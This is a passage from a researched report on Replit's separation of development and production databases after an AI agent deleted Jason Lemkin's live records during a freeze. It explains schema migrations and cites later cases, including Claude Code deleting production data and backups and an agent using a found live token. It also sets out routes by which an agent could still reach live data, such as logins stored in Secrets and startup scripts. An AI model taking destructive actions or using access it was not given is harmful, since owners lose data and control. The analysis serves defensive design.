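When Lemkin replied "Mega improvements - love it!" to Masad, he was responding to a list of promises, and Replit had only begun to release the first of them. Tom's Hardware quoted the reply in the same article that reported he would not trust Replit with any further projects, but two days later he was using it again.

SaaStr's article about the fixes is more reserved than the reply. It gives Replit "kudos (mostly)" and ends with a section headed "A Great Start. But Is It Enough?" It treats the shared database problem as solved and the planning mode as a partial answer to the broken freezes. The article is weak evidence that the fixes worked, because it seems to rely on Replit's announcements and reports no tests of the fixes. Some of the text may not be Lemkin's own, since it switches from "we" to "his executive database" at one point.

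SaaStr's advice to companies is stricter than Lemkin's own practice had been. It recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and earn more by proving reliable, and that any access to production require a person's explicit approval and be logged. It suggests vibe coding for prototypes and less important apps, and ordinary development for systems a business depends on. It also lists features that all such platforms still lack, including a record of every decision and change an agent makes. With such a record, Lemkin might have learned which command emptied his tables.

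Lemkin kept building apps on Replit. He returned on 22 July, when the database beta was one day old, so his return is weak evidence that the new safeguards had persuaded him.

### Two databases with the same name

A published Replit app now uses separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the variable `DATABASE_URL` holds the connection string for the development database in the workspace, where the agent runs its commands, and for the production database in the published app. The same code therefore reaches test records when the agent tries it out and real records when a visitor uses the app.

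If an agent ran `npm run db:push` in such a project and the command emptied the `executives` table, as Lemkin's agent wrote that it had, the command would delete only the rows in the development database. The production database would still hold the records of the 1,206 executives, and visitors to the live app would notice no change.

According to Replit's documentation, the agent "is not able to modify the production database". For most apps, it can still read live data through a read replica, a read-only copy continuously updated from the original. This is similar to the read-only login that could have enforced Lemkin's freeze. The agent can use the replica to help with a customer's problem, for instance by checking whether an order arrived, although very recent entries may take a moment to appear.

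The replica protects live records from deletion, but the agent can still read them and bring a customer's name, telephone number or salary into its conversation. The risk was modest for Lemkin, whose contacts were business records, but it would be greater for a clinic or a payroll firm.

The owner can still change live data by hand, but the production database opens in read-only mode and the owner has to switch on editing first. That step would prevent accidental changes, but it would not stop an owner who had decided to follow bad advice from the agent.

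### What publishing copies

To keep the development and production databases compatible, Replit compares their schemas when the owner publishes a new version of the app and applies the differences to production. It copies changes to tables, columns, indexes (which speed up searches), constraints (rules that values must obey), views (stored queries that behave like tables) and row-level security policies (which control who may see which rows). It does not copy domains, grants, or the small programs stored in the database (functions, procedures and triggers), and it has only limited support for roles.

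Publishing does not copy rows between the databases, except the first time, when Replit offers to fill the new production database with the current development data. Replit advises owners to accept only if that data is safe for a live app, since it may include test accounts and sample records. That advice would matter for a project like Lemkin's, in which the agent had created records for thousands of fictional people.

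| What the agent does in the workspace | Effect on live data at once | Effect when the owner next publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes every row in `executives` | None | None |
| Deletes the table `executives` | None | Replit flags the loss and asks for approval |
| Renames `executives` to `vps` | None | Replit asks whether this is a rename; if the owner does not confirm, the data goes |
| Adds a column for phone numbers | None | The live table gains an empty column |
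| Corrects a misspelt name | None | None; the owner must correct the live record too |
| Adds a trigger | None | None; the live app lacks it |

The second and third rows show the limits of the protection. The agent cannot delete live data itself, but it can make a structural change that will delete live data if the owner approves. The comparison uses drizzle-kit, from the same Drizzle project that the agent named in its confession. Replit has therefore kept the risky kind of command but moved it to the moment of publishing, after a warning and an approval.

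A founder who cannot read code can probably answer a question about whether to delete a table of executives. A question about whether a table was renamed is harder, because "no" sounds cautious but is the destructive answer. To answer correctly, the founder would need to remember that the agent had renamed the table, perhaps two days earlier and without being asked.

### Early complaints and the automated migrations

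The change confused some customers at first. In *Development Database?*, an undated thread on Replit's user forum, a customer reported that the database panel of a published app was suddenly labelled "Development Database", although it held real users' data and the customer could find no production database. Another user explained that Replit had so far changed only the display and was working on moving existing apps to two databases. A further post describes feeling "a bit nervous" whenever the agent pushed changes to a database with live data. An owner who believed the label might have treated real records as disposable.

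Users differed on how much separation they wanted. *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync* accepted that there were good reasons for two databases but found the split annoying for an app under very active development, and asked how to return to the old way. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, an experienced user wanted at least three stages, with staging between development and production.

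The most specific complaint concerns migrations. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who had moved to Replit's database from Supabase, a rival database service, enjoyed letting the agent work directly on the data but found "a huge chunk missing" from the process for changing a live schema. For example, Replit offered no way to restrict a text column in production to a fixed list of values. The user added that Replit's documentation still described production databases as a beta.

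Four forum threads cannot show how common these problems were, especially since people rarely post to say that a database works. The complaint about migrations is still convincing because it follows from the design. With two databases, someone has to repeat every structural change in the live one, and most of Replit's customers could not write the commands themselves. Replit had expected this to some extent, and in its 21 July announcement it promised later improvements that would resolve migration conflicts automatically and move data between the two databases.

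Replit addressed the first of these with automated migrations. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a post on the company's blog, that Replit wanted users to do as little as possible and chose a deterministic method built on drizzle-kit, meaning that the same two schemas always produce the same commands. A language model might write a good migration one time and a destructive one the next.

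Replit thus gave the one step that alters live tables to an ordinary program instead of its agent. The program can still write a harmful command, as the rename shows, but it does so predictably, so Replit's engineers can look for the cases where this happens.

### A text column becomes a fixed list

The change the forum user wanted shows how the current process works. This example is invented, except for the number of executives. The `executives` table has a `status` column that accepts any text. People have entered statuses inconsistently over the months, so the production database contains "active" in 1,100 rows, "Active" in 80 and "on hold" in 26. The development database has ten sample executives, all "active".

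The founder asks the agent to allow only three values: `active`, `on_hold` and `placed`. In PostgreSQL, the database system that Replit uses, a fixed list of this kind is called an enum. The agent changes the definition in the code and applies it to the development database, where the commands might be:

`CREATE TYPE exec_status AS ENUM ('active', 'on_hold', 'placed');`

`ALTER TABLE executives ALTER COLUMN status TYPE exec_status USING status::exec_status;`

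The last part of the second command converts each existing text value to the matching item on the list. All ten sample rows match, so the change succeeds, and the founder sees a drop-down menu in the app. When the founder publishes, Replit finds that the production database still stores the values as text and prepares the same conversion there. But production has rows that the sample data did not contain. PostgreSQL distinguishes capital from small letters, so "Active" is not on the list. Neither is "on hold", because it lacks the underscore.

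| Step | Development database | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Text; 10 "active" | Text; 1,100 "active", 80 "Active", 26 "on hold" |
| The agent makes the change | List; 10 rows converted | No change |
| The founder publishes, and Replit tries the conversion on a temporary copy | No change | The copy rejects the conversion; live data stays as it was |
| The founder corrects 106 live values | No change | Text; 1,180 "active", 26 "on_hold" |
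| The founder publishes again, tests a preview and approves | No change | List; 1,206 rows converted |

The failure in the third row is correct behavior. PostgreSQL rejects the whole conversion if one value does not fit, so the attempt would have left the records intact even on the live database. Trying it on a copy also avoids interrupting the published app.

The founder then has to correct the 106 values, because the agent is not allowed to. The agent can write a short command for this, and the founder can run it on the production database in a minute. But the founder, who has never written such a command, would be running it on live data, trusting that the agent got it right. Once the founder has changed "on hold" to "on_hold", a page that looks for executives "on hold" finds nobody until the new version goes live, because the published app is still running the old code.

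A tool can also make the two schemas match by deleting the old column and creating a new one under the same name, but this erases the status of all 1,206 executives. Replit's process should flag this data loss before the founder approves the change.

The forum user's problem may have had a simpler cause than inconsistent spelling. PostgreSQL does not convert text into a custom list unless the command includes an explicit instruction like the `USING` part above, so a migration tool that omits it will fail even when every value fits. A later post in the same thread reports a migration conflict, and Replit's current documentation still warns that changes of data type need care because they can fail if existing values do not convert. The automated process lets people who do not program make such changes, though some remain difficult.

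### The move to Replit's own servers

Until late 2025, Neon hosted both development and production databases for Replit. Since 4 December 2025, Replit has hosted new development databases on its own servers, in a system called Helium, while production databases have stayed with Neon. According to Replit's *Database Upgrade*, Replit automatically moves each app's older development database once, when the owner next opens the project in the editor. The move takes between a few minutes and a few hours. It raises the storage limit from 10 to 20 gigabytes, or to 50 on the more expensive plans.

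Replit presents the move as a gain in speed and storage. It probably also makes the separation a little more reliable, because an owner or an agent can quickly see that a `DATABASE_URL` containing "helium" leads to a development database. An address containing "neon.tech" may belong to either a production database or an older development database that Replit has not moved yet.

With the move to Helium, Replit also began creating a production database automatically when an owner first publishes an app, provided that the development database contains data. Owners of apps on the older Neon system have to turn on a setting while publishing. Founders who know nothing about databases are the most likely to leave that setting off, so automatic creation is the more valuable protection.

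A serious gap remained until the following summer. Under the Neon system, a user who forked an app (made a separate copy of the project) also copied its connection string, so the fork and the original used the same database. Someone who forked a live app to experiment safely would have given the agent in the new project access to the original's data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Masad had promised to prevent such deletions "categorically". The shutdown apparently disrupted some published apps, since Replit now has instructions for owners whose apps stopped working or lost access to their data. No published report describes an agent deleting live records through a fork.

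### Where the separation ends

Replit's protection applies to the production database that Replit manages, and an app has no such database until its owner publishes it. If a founder loads real contacts into an unfinished app, as Lemkin did, those contacts are in the development database, where the agent may change and delete them. To protect them, the owner has to publish the app or keep a copy elsewhere.

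Replit's rule for its own production databases also does not cover apps with their own connection string. A customer can store the login for an outside database, such as one at Supabase, in the project's Secrets, which holds passwords and keys. Replit advises owners to check there if they are unsure which database their app uses, and writes that the agent can look through Secrets too. If the login permits deletion, Replit's rule does not limit what the agent can do with it. Replit also warns owners not to paste the production connection string into a chat, because it includes the password. Doing so in a conversation with the agent would give it the access that Replit had taken away.

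Some users remove the separation on purpose. In the thread about keeping the databases in sync, one reply suggested telling the agent to use a single database for both development and production. Another recommended entering the development database's address and password in the published app's settings, which restores the arrangement under which Lemkin lost his contacts. A third user reported success on the Neon system and proposed having the agent write a script to push development data to production, but was unsure whether it would work with the new databases. Replit can hardly prevent all of this, since an app's owner has a right to decide which database it uses. It could warn owners when both environments use the same database, but the documentation describes only a check that owners make by hand.

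Even with separate databases, the agent's code could still damage live data, because the published app must be able to write to the production database to save a new customer. Suppose the agent adds a step that clears old test records whenever the program starts. In the workspace, the step removes ten sample rows. After the owner publishes the app, the same step runs with the live login and may remove real records. The agent itself never accesses the production database, and Replit's comparison of the schemas finds no difference to flag. A preview of the release might reveal the missing records if the owner thinks to look for them. The separation at least gives the owner a chance to catch the mistake before it affects live data.

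Two deletions in 2026, neither of them on Replit, had similar causes. DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, had nothing separating its migration work from its live system in February, when Anthropic's Claude Code ran destructive Terraform commands that deleted both the production database and the backups, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). Terraform is a tool that creates and removes servers. At PocketOS in April, the agent was working in a test environment but found a token that also gave access to the live system.

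The OECD's summary says DataTalks.Club lost 2.5 years of data, but that claim needs some caution because the OECD made an error about Lemkin's data. The PocketOS case is a more relevant warning for Replit's customers. Even with a separate development database, a Replit project's agent can bypass the separation in the same way if the project's Secrets contain a live login to an outside database.
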